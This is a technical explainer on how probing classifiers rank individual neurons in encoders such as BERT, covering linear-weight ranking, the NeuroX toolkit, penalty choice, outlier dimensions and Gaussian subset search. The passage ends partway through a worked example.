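# Ranking the neurons a probing classifier relies on, and comparing them across encoders

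## What a probe is, and what counts as a neuron

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict a labelled property of language, such as tense or part of speech, from the internal activations of a larger neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what a translation system or language model has learned about grammar from text. Each dimension of the activations is called a neuron, and a neuron ranking orders the neurons by their estimated importance for the property. Researchers can use the ranking to study how many neurons are needed to predict tense, or whether tense in Spanish and French depends on the same neurons.

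A probe can learn to predict the tense of English verbs from the activations of an encoder, which is a network (or part of one) that turns text into vectors. For example, BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each word of the sentence "She walked home" into a vector of 768 numbers, called activations. An annotator has already marked "walked" as past. A few thousand such sentences give a table with one row per verb, 768 columns of activations and a last column for tense, either "past" or "present". The probe learns to predict the last column from the others. Tense is the property, and "past" is one of its labels. The encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe trains.

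Belinkov (2021) formalizes this in *Probing Classifiers*. A model f maps an input x to an output y, and f_l(x) is its representation of x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, such as tense. The two are trained separately, and g's training does not involve the task that f originally learned. A high score for g therefore shows that the vectors correlate with tense, but not whether f uses tense in its own predictions.

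Most early probing work tested only whether a property is predictable. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, call this extrinsic probing. Intrinsic probing also identifies which dimensions carry the property and how many are needed. Tense, for example, is predictable, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked at where it is encoded in multilingual BERT, a version of BERT that covers over a hundred languages. When they plotted English verbs on just two of the model's 768 dimensions, past and present forms fell largely into separate clusters.

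### Two meanings of "neuron"

The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature, and the difference affects what a ranking is a ranking of.

In studies of BERT-type encoders, "neuron" mostly means one dimension of a layer's output vector. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) defines it this way for translation and language models, and *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) keeps the definition even where the dimension is part of the output of a whole transformer block. By this definition, a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons. A survey by the same group, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), extends the term to any single output dimension of any component, so an attention head in BERT-base has 64 neurons.

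Other researchers reserve the word "neuron" for a hidden unit inside the feed-forward block of a transformer layer. This block works on one word position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector h by a weight matrix W, adds a bias b, applies a non-linear function σ to each resulting number separately, and projects the result back to the original size. The hidden units are the outputs of σ, a = σ(W·h + b), leaving aside a normalisation step. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probe these units because σ acts on each one separately, which makes a single unit more likely to mean something on its own than a coordinate of the layer's output, since those coordinates are in principle arbitrary. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) also counts feed-forward units as neurons when it looks for those that respond to phrases and sentences in six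 large language models.

The meaning of "neuron" remains unsettled in work on newer models. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons from the layer outputs of Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, much as the BERT studies did. A finding that "ten neurons suffice" is hard to compare across papers without knowing which kind of neuron each paper counted.

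### From sentences to a table of activations

One decision to make before ranking neurons is which layers to include. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranks the 768 neurons in each of layers 2, 7 and 12 separately. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use only the final layer. Durrani and colleagues join the embedding layer and the twelve layers above it into one vector of 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons and rank them together. The top 1% is about 100 neurons in that vector but only about 8 in a single layer, so a percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of neurons.

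Another decision is how to represent a word that the encoder splits. BERT-type models cut rarer words into pieces and produce one vector per piece, while the tense or case label belongs to the whole word. In *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021), Ács, Kádár and Kornai found that multilingual BERT splits 14.3% of English words, 67.3% of Finnish ones and 75.7% of Korean ones. They then compared ways of getting one vector from the pieces. For the case of Finnish nouns, a choice among twelve labels, a probe on the first piece reached 33.0% accuracy and a probe on the last piece 90.7%, as expected for a language that marks case at the end of the word. For Arabic case, the first piece did slightly better than the last, 76.5% against 73.3%.

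Neuron studies generally represent a word by either its last piece, as Durrani and colleagues do, or the average of all its pieces, as in Antverg and Belinkov's work and that of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares the two on the multilingual models mT5 and ByT5, and the last piece scores about 7 points higher on mT5 (82.6% against 75.3%) and 6 points higher on ByT5. Studies that pool differently give their probes different vectors, and that alone may explain some of the disagreement between their rankings.

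The labels come from annotated corpora. The standard source for English is the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For work across languages, it is Universal Dependencies, a set of treebanks that share one annotation scheme. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues convert its labels to UniMorph, an inventory of grammatical attributes and their values, in which the English verb "has" is third person, singular and present. They drop any label with fewer than 100 distinct word forms in any part of the data, which removes the Spanish future tense, among other labels. Antverg and Belinkov probe only words that carry the property, so they exclude the English word "pizza" when probing for gender. Dalvi and colleagues used automatic taggers instead of human labels on 20,000 sentences, so any tagging errors carry over into the ranking.

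The choice of negative examples matters as much as the labels. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may find neurons that respond to people in general.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues split the data into three parts. They fit the probe on the training part, select neurons using the development (or validation) part, and report scores on the test part. The development part is separate because a search through thousands of candidate sets will turn up a few that look good by luck.

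### The classifier and its penalties

The usual probe is logistic regression. For each label it has one weight per neuron. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the totals into probabilities:

P(label l | z) = exp(θ_l · z) / Σ exp(θ_l′ · z)

Here z is the activation vector, θ_l holds the weights for label l, and the sum runs over all labels l′. If the total for "past" exceeds the total for "present" by 2, the probability of "past" is 0.88.

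With thousands of neurons and limited data, such a model can fit noise, so researchers add a penalty on large weights to the loss that training minimises. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and their weights must add up to 1. Putting all the weight on one neuron makes both sums 1. Splitting it equally leaves the L1 sum at 1 but lowers the L2 sum to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. L2 therefore spreads weight over neurons that duplicate each other, while L1 doesn't favour either split and pushes the weights of dispensable neurons to exactly zero. Dalvi and colleagues use both penalties together, which is called elastic net.

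Wang and colleagues use this difference in training a probe to distinguish grammatical sentences from ones with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. They raise the L1 penalty until only 0.01% of the weights are nonzero, which leaves about ten neurons across all layers, and then train a new L2 probe on those ten. This second probe works well on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Probes trained on equally small random sets of neurons do worse, but still well enough to suggest that the information is spread through most layers.

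### Scores: accuracy, information and selectivity

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a probe. In Latin, the probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label also gives 65%.

Their preferred measure starts from entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average uncertainty about a label before looking at any neuron. If half of all verbs are past and half present, the entropy is 1 bit; if the split is 90% to 10%, it is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which seeing the activations reduces this uncertainty. Nobody can compute it exactly for vectors like these, so they use the probe to estimate it. The probe's average value of −log₂ P(correct label) on held-out words gives an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and subtracting that from the entropy gives a lower limit on the mutual information. Dividing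 this lower limit by the entropy gives the normalised mutual information. With 1 bit of entropy and 0.25 bits remaining, it is 0.75, meaning that the activations remove at least three quarters of the uncertainty about the label. For the Latin probe, it was roughly zero.

A probe can also score well by memorising words. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), a probe may learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how well a probe can do by memorising. The task gives every word type a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might be labelled a determiner in every sentence. A probe can solve this task only by memorising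 the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

Control tasks can also be designed for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes the states of language models at successive points in a chain of reasoning, where a probe could use the position in the chain as a shortcut. One of its control tasks therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label.

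### Why nobody can search all the subsets

Ideally one would try every set of neurons and keep the best, but there are too many sets. Each set either contains a given neuron or leaves it out, so 768 neurons have 2^768 subsets, a 232-digit number. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, note that this is far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Fixing the size of the set in advance makes the search feasible only when the sets are very small. There are 294,528 pairs of neurons, which could all be tested, but about 10^79 sets of fifty.

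Scoring each neuron by itself can also miss the best subset, because high-scoring neurons may duplicate each other and neurons that score poorly alone may be informative in combination. Finding the best subset is in general NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Even adding one neuron at a time, with the probe retrained for every candidate, takes more than 37,000 training runs to pick fifty neurons for a single property.

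As a partial exception, Gurnee and colleagues use an optimisation method that provably finds the best set of neurons when the set is small. But they first discard most neurons with a quick filter, so the set is only guaranteed to be the best among the neurons that remain. A full ranking of all 768 neurons is always an approximation, and there is no known best ordering to check it against.

### Origins

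Researchers were interested in single units before these methods existed. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to read *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time. By colouring the text according to a cell's activation, they found cells that tracked the length of a line or switched on inside quotation marks. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, observed that it is hard to draw firm quantitative conclusions from such pictures, and the approach becomes less useful as networks grow. The most famous single unit is the "sentiment neuron" that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a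 network of 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews. A threshold on one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096, and fixing that unit at a positive or negative value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. The unit looked less important after Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that removing it barely reduced the classifier's performance and that a hundred random neurons did better than it did alone. In later language models, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found sentiment mostly along a single direction, which can be a weighted mixture of many neurons.

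Systematic rankings of neurons appeared at the end of 2018. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked the neurons of translation encoders without labels, assuming that a neuron matters if independently trained networks contain one that behaves like it. They found a tense neuron that activated positively on "recognizes" and negatively on "published". A month later, Dalvi and colleagues, largely the same team, added a ranking that uses labels and calculated each neuron's importance from the weights of a trained probe.

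## Ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe

Linear weight ranking orders neurons by the absolute size of their weights in a linear probe, because a neuron with a large weight can change the prediction more than a neuron with a small one. Dalvi and colleagues, who call the method Linguistic Correlation Analysis, use a linear probe because its weights can be read directly in this way. But the weights also depend on the regularization penalties, the scale of the activations and whether other neurons carry the same information. Any of these can change the ranking with little effect on the probe's accuracy.

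### The probe and its loss

The probe is the logistic regression from the previous section. For the 9,984 neurons of BERT-base and the 44 part-of-speech tags that Durrani and colleagues use, it has 439,296 weights. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log P(l_i | x_i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first sum runs over the training words, and P(l_i | x_i) is the probability the probe gives to the correct label of word i. A probability of 0.88 adds 0.13 to the loss, and a probability of 0.50 adds 0.69. The other two sums, the L1 and L2 penalties, run over all the weights, and the researcher sets their strengths, λ₁ and λ₂.

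Besides preventing overfitting, the penalties affect how neurons are ranked. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' totals, so many sets of weights make the same predictions. A neuron with a weight of 2 for "past" and 0 for "present" has the same effect as one with weights of 1 and −1, or 5 and 3. All three pairs fit the data equally well, but a weight of 5 would put the neuron much higher in the ranking. The sum of squares is 4 for the first pair, 2 for the second and 34 for the third, so an L2 penalty leads to 1 and −1. An L1 penalty rules out 5 and 3 but is the same for the other two pairs.

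Dalvi and colleagues also check that the probe has learned something before they use its weights to rank neurons. They compare it with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. For English parts of speech, the probe on their translation encoder scored 93.5% and the baseline 91.6%. But for French morphological tags, the probe scored 88.0% and the baseline 89.5%, so the French neuron ranking comes from a probe that did worse than the baseline.

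### What each penalty selects

L2 splits weight evenly between exact duplicates, while L1 is the same however the weight is split. Most related neurons are not exact duplicates, though. Suppose that neuron 2 always has nine tenths of the activation of neuron 1, and that the probe needs the two weights to satisfy w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1. The cheapest solution depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Weight of neuron 1 | Weight of neuron 2 |
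|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 1.00 | 0 |
| L2 only | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Both, with λ₁ = λ₂ | 0.58 | 0.47 |

L1 drops neuron 2, although that neuron carries the same signal as the one it keeps. A ranking from an L1 probe can therefore be short but omit neurons almost as informative as those at the top. L2 keeps both neurons, but it rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so neurons with little or no information also keep small weights.

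Elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, keeps groups of related neurons while removing many useless ones. Dalvi and colleagues chose it because they expected a network to encode some properties in single specialised neurons and others across a group.

### From weights to a ranking

The ranking for a single label sorts neurons by the absolute value of their weights for that label. The sign does not matter, because a strongly negative weight is as informative as a strongly positive one. For example, the tense neuron that Bau and colleagues found would have a negative weight for "past".

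A ranking for the whole property has to merge the lists of all its labels. Dalvi and colleagues do this with a rising threshold:

1. For each label, add up the absolute weights of all neurons. This total is the label's weight mass.
2. Set a low threshold, such as 1% of the weight mass.
3. For each label, take neurons from the largest weight downwards until their weights add up to the threshold. The neuron that reaches or crosses it is included.
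4. Append to the ranking every neuron that this step reached for at least one label and that is not yet in the ranking.
5. Raise the threshold and repeat until it is 100%.

In this example, a linear probe predicts two labels, A and B, from six neurons. The absolute weights of neurons 1 to 6 are 0.50, 0.05, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for label A, and 0.05, 0.40, 0.30, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05 for label B. Each label's weight mass, the sum of its absolute weights, is 1.00.

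| Threshold | Reached for A | Reached for B | Appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 50% | 1 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 1, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 85% | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 100% | all | all | 6 |

Neurons 1 and 2 rank first together, followed by 3, 5, 4 and 6. Because the threshold is a share of each label's own mass, a label with small weights throughout counts as much as one with large weights.

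Adding up each neuron's weights would give a different order. Neuron 3 has a total of 0.55, the same as neuron 1 and more than neuron 2, which has 0.45. The algorithm still ranks neuron 3 after both because it does not have the largest weight for either label. This favours neurons that matter a lot for one label over neurons that matter moderately for several.

Ties at the top of the ranking are a practical problem. The neuron with the largest weight for each label enters at the first step, however low the threshold, so with 44 part-of-speech tags, up to 44 neurons can share first place. NeuroX, the group's open-source toolkit, raises the threshold in steps of 1% by default and lists the neurons within a step in arbitrary order. The "top ten neurons for part of speech" may therefore be an arbitrary ten out of 44. Smaller steps separate neurons further down the ranking but not those at the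 top. NeuroX also returns the position at which each step begins, so a researcher can see which neurons entered together.

Dalvi and colleagues count the neurons for a label by taking the largest weights that together make up 25% of the label's total weight mass. By this measure, months of the year needed only a couple of neurons, while nouns needed several dozen. The count depends on the probe's L1 and L2 penalties as well as on the encoder, because L2 spreads the mass over more neurons and L1 concentrates it in fewer.

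### Choosing the penalties

Dalvi and colleagues trained probes for English parts of speech with 81 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂, using nine values of each from 0 to 1. Without either penalty, the probe's accuracy was 94.01%. The table shows its accuracy with one penalty or with both at the same strength (1e-5 means 0.00001).

| Strength λ | L1 only | L2 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 93.95% | 94.01% | 93.95% |
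| 1e-5 | 93.41% | 94.01% | 93.40% |
| 1e-4 | 90.87% | 93.99% | 90.85% |
| 1e-3 | 82.80% | 93.71% | 82.71% |
| 1e-2 | 47.73% | 91.28% | 46.06% |
| 1e-1 | 14.30% | 80.51% | 14.30% |

L1 reduces accuracy at much lower strengths than L2 because most weights are small and L2 squares them. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the L1 sum but only 0.01 to the L2 sum. When accuracy is down to 14.30%, the penalty has presumably removed nearly all the weights, leaving a probe that gives every word the same tag.

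Dalvi and colleagues set both penalty strengths to 1e-5 for all their tasks and languages, which lowered accuracy by 0.61 points. The grid only weakly supports that choice, because all sixteen combinations with both strengths at 1e-5 or below score between 93.40% and 94.01%, and we can't tell from accuracy which one produces the best ranking.

Durrani and colleagues found choosing the values by hand "cumbersome and error-prone" and replaced it with an automatic search. For each pair of strengths they train a probe, rank the neurons and calculate a score:

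S(λ₁, λ₂) = α(A_t − A_b) − β(A_z − A_l)

- A_t is the probe's accuracy when it keeps only the top 20% of neurons and the activations of all others are zero.
- A_b is its accuracy when it keeps only the bottom 20%.
- A_z is the accuracy of a probe with all neurons and no penalty.
- A_l is the accuracy of the probe with all neurons and the penalties under test.
- α and β set the importance of the two differences. Both are 0.5.

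The score is high if the top neurons do much better than the bottom ones and the penalties cost little accuracy. For parts of speech in BERT, the development-set accuracies were 90.32% with the top neurons, 17.99% with the bottom ones and 96.10% with all of them. If the probe without penalties had scored 96.50%, a figure invented for this example, the result would be

S = 0.5 × (90.32 − 17.99) − 0.5 × (96.50 − 96.10) = 36.17 − 0.20 = 35.97

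The gap between top and bottom neurons contributes almost the whole score. A pair of regularization strengths that lowers accuracy by five points more than another pair still scores higher if it widens the gap by more than five points. A strong L1 penalty can do that almost automatically. If it leaves weights on only 10% of the neurons, the top 20% predict as accurately as the full probe, and the bottom 20% have no weights to predict with. The gap is then as wide as it can be, even if the neurons without weights carry plenty of information. A high S therefore shows that the probe concentrates its weight on few neurons, but it doesn't show that those neurons are the most informative.

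For parts of speech in BERT, the search selected λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.01. The same pair gives 81.80% in the grid of Dalvi and colleagues, more than 12 points below their probe without penalties. For CCG supertagging, which assigns each word one of 1,272 tags for its syntactic role, the search on BERT selected much weaker penalties of 1e-5 and 1e-6. Penalty strengths do not carry over from one encoder or task to another, so each ranking needs its own search.

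Durrani and colleagues fix the share of neurons at 20%, a figure they call arbitrary, while they choose the penalty strengths, and they choose the number of neurons afterwards. This takes about 164 evaluations. Eight values for each of the two strengths give 64 pairs, so testing every pair with 100 different shares would take 6,400. Including the extraction of activations, their procedure took between 3 and 18 hours per task on one graphics card.

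### Finding the smallest sufficient set

After ranking the neurons, Durrani and colleagues look for the smallest number of top neurons that predicts the property about as well as the whole encoder. They train a reference probe, called the oracle, on all neurons. Then they train a new probe on the top 1% of neurons, another on the top 2%, and so on, and stop when the accuracy is no more than δ percentage points below the oracle's.

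For parts of speech in BERT, the oracle scored 96.04%, so with δ = 0.5 a smaller probe had to reach 95.54%. A probe using the top 400 neurons (4%) scored 95.86%. It also had less capacity to memorise words, and its selectivity was 31.68 points, compared with 14.45 for the probe using all neurons. With δ = 2, the set shrank to 250 neurons, and a probe using them scored 93.70% on the test words, slightly outside the tolerance.

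A statement such as "400 neurons suffice" should therefore include the value of δ. The number also depends on the ranking, because the procedure adds neurons in rank order and can't skip any. If the top two neurons are duplicates and the third adds something new, the procedure needs all three, although the first and third would be enough. The result is therefore an upper limit on the number of neurons needed, and a better ranking could lower it.

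### Neurons on different scales

A weight is large partly because a neuron is informative and partly because its activations are small. Suppose a neuron's activations lie between −1 and 1 and its weight is 0.8. If someone multiplies all its activations by 10, a probe without penalties gives it a weight of 0.08, and every prediction stays the same:

0.8 × z = 0.08 × (10z)

Beside a neuron with a weight of 0.3, the rescaled neuron drops from first place to second, although it carries exactly the same information.

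Penalties add a distortion in the other direction. With the smaller weight, the neuron's contribution to the L1 sum falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and its contribution to the L2 sum from 0.64 to 0.0064. Neurons with large activations need only small weights, which add little to the penalty, so a probe trained with penalties relies on them more. In the near-duplicate example, L1 kept neuron 1 only because its activations were a ninth larger than neuron 2's.

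The remedy is to standardise the activations before training the probe. For each neuron, one subtracts the mean μ over the training words and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Every neuron then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its weight measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. The two near-duplicates become exact duplicates. However, a neuron that hardly varies gets the same spread as the others, which amplifies any noise in it.

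Standardising activations matters especially when several layers share one ranking, as in the work of Durrani and colleagues. If one layer's activations are ten times smaller than another's, its neurons need weights ten times as large to make the same contribution, so they rank higher. The layer then seems to hold more of the property than it does.

### Outlier dimensions

Neurons can differ enormously in scale. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined what they call rogue dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's final layer, one dimension had an average activation of 180.0, while the other 767 averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. In the two layers before it, a single dimension accounted for over 99% of the average cosine similarity (a common measure of how alike two vectors are) between random words.

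A weight of only 0.01 on the XLNet dimension would add 1.8 to a label's total for an average word. A neuron with an activation of 0.77 and a weight of 1.0 would add only 0.77, yet it would rank far higher by raw weight. Most of this difference comes from the mean, which is the same for every word and so cannot help to tell past from present. Subtracting the mean is not always enough, because Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet also varied exceptionally widely. Those layers required dividing by the standard deviation too. They also tested removing the strongest directions of variation from the vectors, but this is less suitable for ranking neurons because those directions can mix many neurons.

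Deleting the outliers is risky because they can carry information. Rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, and the response to full stops could help a part-of-speech probe that has a punctuation tag. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), outlier dimensions in language models favour frequent tokens. Frequency could also help a probe, because determiners and prepositions are mostly frequent words.

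Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, in *BERT Busters* (2021), trace outliers to large scaling factors and biases that occur in the same dimension throughout the network. They found outliers in six models of the BERT family and in ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests another explanation, that outliers arise because a layer's output has to serve several purposes at once. In the experiment, models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for the answer. An outlier also appeared in a fixed dimension of the new channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made it stronger. This suggests that outliers serve some function in the network and that changing the architecture may not remove them.

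The problem also varies greatly between recent models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models and found activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Their linear probes for English inflection, such as tense and number, still stayed about 90% to 100% accurate across the layers. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the weights are comparable, and a researcher has to check the activations themselves.

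### Neurons that carry the same information

Standardising does not help with duplicates. If a probe needs a total weight of 1.0 on a signal that two identical neurons carry, L2 regularisation gives each of them 0.5. A third neuron, the only one carrying a different signal, would then rank first with a weight of 0.6. With only one copy of the duplicated neuron, its weight would be 1.0 and it would rank first. With ten copies, each would get 0.1.

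The more neurons share a signal, the lower each of them ranks, even though the encoder represents that signal more robustly. An L1 penalty doesn't solve this, since two neurons that carry the same signal may get weights of 1.0 and 0 in one training run and 0.3 and 0.7 in the next. Elastic net splits the weight evenly between them, as L2 does.

Duplicate neurons are common enough to affect the ranking. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023), in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*, attribute the duplication partly to dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. They suggest grouping neurons that behave alike and keeping one from each group before training the probe. This stops the probe from spreading weight across similar neurons, but each remaining neuron now represents its whole group. If two studies keep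 different neurons from the same group, their rankings will seem to disagree.

### The NeuroX toolkit

*NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) presented the original version of the toolkit, a graphical tool for ranking neurons, viewing their activations on a text, switching them off and changing their values. The 2023 version is a Python library that works with language models from Hugging Face. It includes linear probes with L1, L2 or both penalties, as well as the Gaussian and mean-difference rankings. It also has a method that compares the words on which a neuron is highly active with the words that have the label, and another that ranks neurons by their activations across the contexts in which a concept appears. The library can also mask neurons, calculate selectivity and measure how far different rankings agree. When a property has no annotated data, it can label words by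 a rule, such as ending in "-ing", although that rule also labels "king".

NeuroX's code differs from the published method in ways that affect the weights. Both penalties are zero unless the user sets them, and the training function does not standardise the activations. The L2 penalty is the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas the paper uses the sum itself. A note in the code describes the two as equivalent because a different λ₂ can make up for the change, but this requires a new search for λ₂ rather than a value copied from the paper. With the same λ₂, the paper's penalty shrinks each weight twenty times as strongly when the square root is 10. The code also trains by ordinary gradient steps, so L1 tends to leave unneeded weights close to zero rather than exactly zero.

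Saving activations in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision halves the storage, but it is a poor choice for models with extreme outliers because 16-bit numbers near 8,000 are spaced 4 apart.

Development of the toolkit appears to have stopped. As of May 2025, the code had last changed on October 4, 2023, and 22 issues were open, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. A later snapshot, Ecosyste.ms' *neurox*, shows one new issue and no proposed code changes over the preceding year. PyPI still offers NeuroX 1.0.9, which dates from about 2021. Its description there mentions only linear weight ranking, so anyone who wants the methods of the 2023 version probably has to install it from the code repository. Linear weight ranking can be done without the toolkit, since the probe and the threshold algorithm take only a few dozen lines of Python.

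## Ranking neurons by searching for the most informative subset

A subset search looks for the neurons that best predict a property together. Linear weight ranking splits the weight among neurons that carry the same signal, so each of them ranks lower. A subset search instead gives full credit to the first of these neurons it selects and almost none to the rest. Scoring the many possible subsets takes a lot of computation. Two probes reduce it because they are trained once and can then predict from any set of neurons.

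### The objective and the greedy search

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues look for the set C of k neurons with the highest log-likelihood on held-out words:

C* = argmax Σ log P(l_i | h_i,C), over all sets C of k neurons

Here l_i is the correct label of word i, and h_i,C holds only the activations of the neurons in C. The set that maximises this sum also maximises the estimate of mutual information, because the entropy of the labels is the same for every set. The same framework could use other criteria, such as accuracy or the weights of a linear probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expect log-likelihood to be more robust than weights.

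Greedy selection approximates the best set by adding one neuron at a time. It scores every neuron alone and keeps the best one, then scores every pair that contains this neuron and keeps the best pair, and so on. It ranks the neurons in the order it adds them.

If every candidate set needs its own probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons takes 768 + 767 + ... + 719 = 37,175 probes. (Stańczak and colleagues give 37,893, which is the sum for 51 neurons.) Training one ordinary linear probe on all the neurons and reusing its weights doesn't solve this, because those weights were fitted with every neuron present. If ten identical neurons each have a weight of 0.1, a set that contains only one of them gets a tenth of the signal.

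A greedy ranking also has to be interpreted differently from a ranking by weight. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues stop after selecting 50 neurons, so the other 718 are unranked. Some of those may be highly informative but left out only because they duplicate a neuron selected earlier.

### The Gaussian probe

The probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describes the activations for each label with a multivariate Gaussian, which is a bell curve in many dimensions. For tense, it works like this:

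1. For the past verbs in the training data, calculate the mean activation of each neuron, which gives a vector μ of 768 numbers, and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which gives a 768 × 768 matrix Σ. Do the same for the present verbs.
2. Calculate the share of each label in the training data, p(past) and p(present).
3. For a new verb with activations h, calculate the density N(h | μ, Σ) under each label's Gaussian. It is high if h is close to the label's mean, relative to how widely that label's activations spread.
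4. Combine the two with Bayes' rule:

P(past | h) = p(past) N(h | μ_past, Σ_past) / [p(past) N(h | μ_past, Σ_past) + p(present) N(h | μ_present, Σ_present)]

Dropping some dimensions of a Gaussian leaves a Gaussian over the rest, with their means and covariances unchanged. A probe for neurons 3, 17 and 52 therefore uses just those three entries of each μ and the matching rows and columns of each Σ. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call such a probe decomposable. Their experiments on 36 languages and two kinds of word vector took less than three days on one graphics card.

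Because each label has its own covariance matrix, the boundary between labels can be curved. For example, a neuron might stay near zero for present verbs but be either strongly positive or strongly negative for past verbs, with a mean of zero for both. A linear probe can make little use of this neuron, but the Gaussian probe can use the difference in spread.

The covariance matrices need some care. The Irish data contain only 327 feminine words for training, and 327 points can't fill 768 dimensions. In some directions their variance is exactly zero, so the density is undefined. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian prior, which acts like a small amount of extra data. Apart from a very small term, the covariance estimate becomes

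Σ = (Λ₀ + S) / (N + 2d + 4)

where S is the sum of the squared deviations and cross-products over the label's N words, d is the number of neurons, and Λ₀ is a diagonal matrix containing the variance of each neuron. Adding Λ₀ gives every direction some variance. The prior has a side effect, though. With 768 neurons, it adds 1,540 to the divisor. For the 9,359 English past-tense words, the estimated variances are about 86% of those in the data, but for the Irish feminine words they are only about 18%. Rare labels get Gaussians that are much too narrow, which probably makes the probe overconfident.

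A more basic problem is that activations often don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two neurons in fastText, an older model that gives a word the same vector in every context, that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese. Their probe did not favour these neurons because the activations were not jointly Gaussian, and the researchers discovered the pair only by fitting a different distribution. An informative neuron can therefore rank low because the probe models its activations poorly.

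For the same reason, the estimated information can fall when a neuron is added, although true mutual information never does. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' plots for grammatical case, the estimate starts to fall after a certain number of neurons. They keep selecting because a neuron that lowers the log-likelihood may still raise accuracy. Their main score for a set is therefore the highest estimate for any of its subsets, which can't fall as the set grows. By this measure, recovering a reasonable amount of the information took about 35 neurons on average in multilingual BERT, compared with about 10 in fastText.

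### A worked example

In this invented example, past and present verbs are equally common, and the probe has three neurons. Their means are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 for past verbs and −1.0, −0.9 and −0.5 for present verbs. Within each label, every neuron has a variance of 1. Neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.9, and neuron 3 is uncorrelated with both. There are four held-out verbs:

| Verb | Label | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
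|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | past | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| saw | past | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| runs | present | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| eats | present | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |

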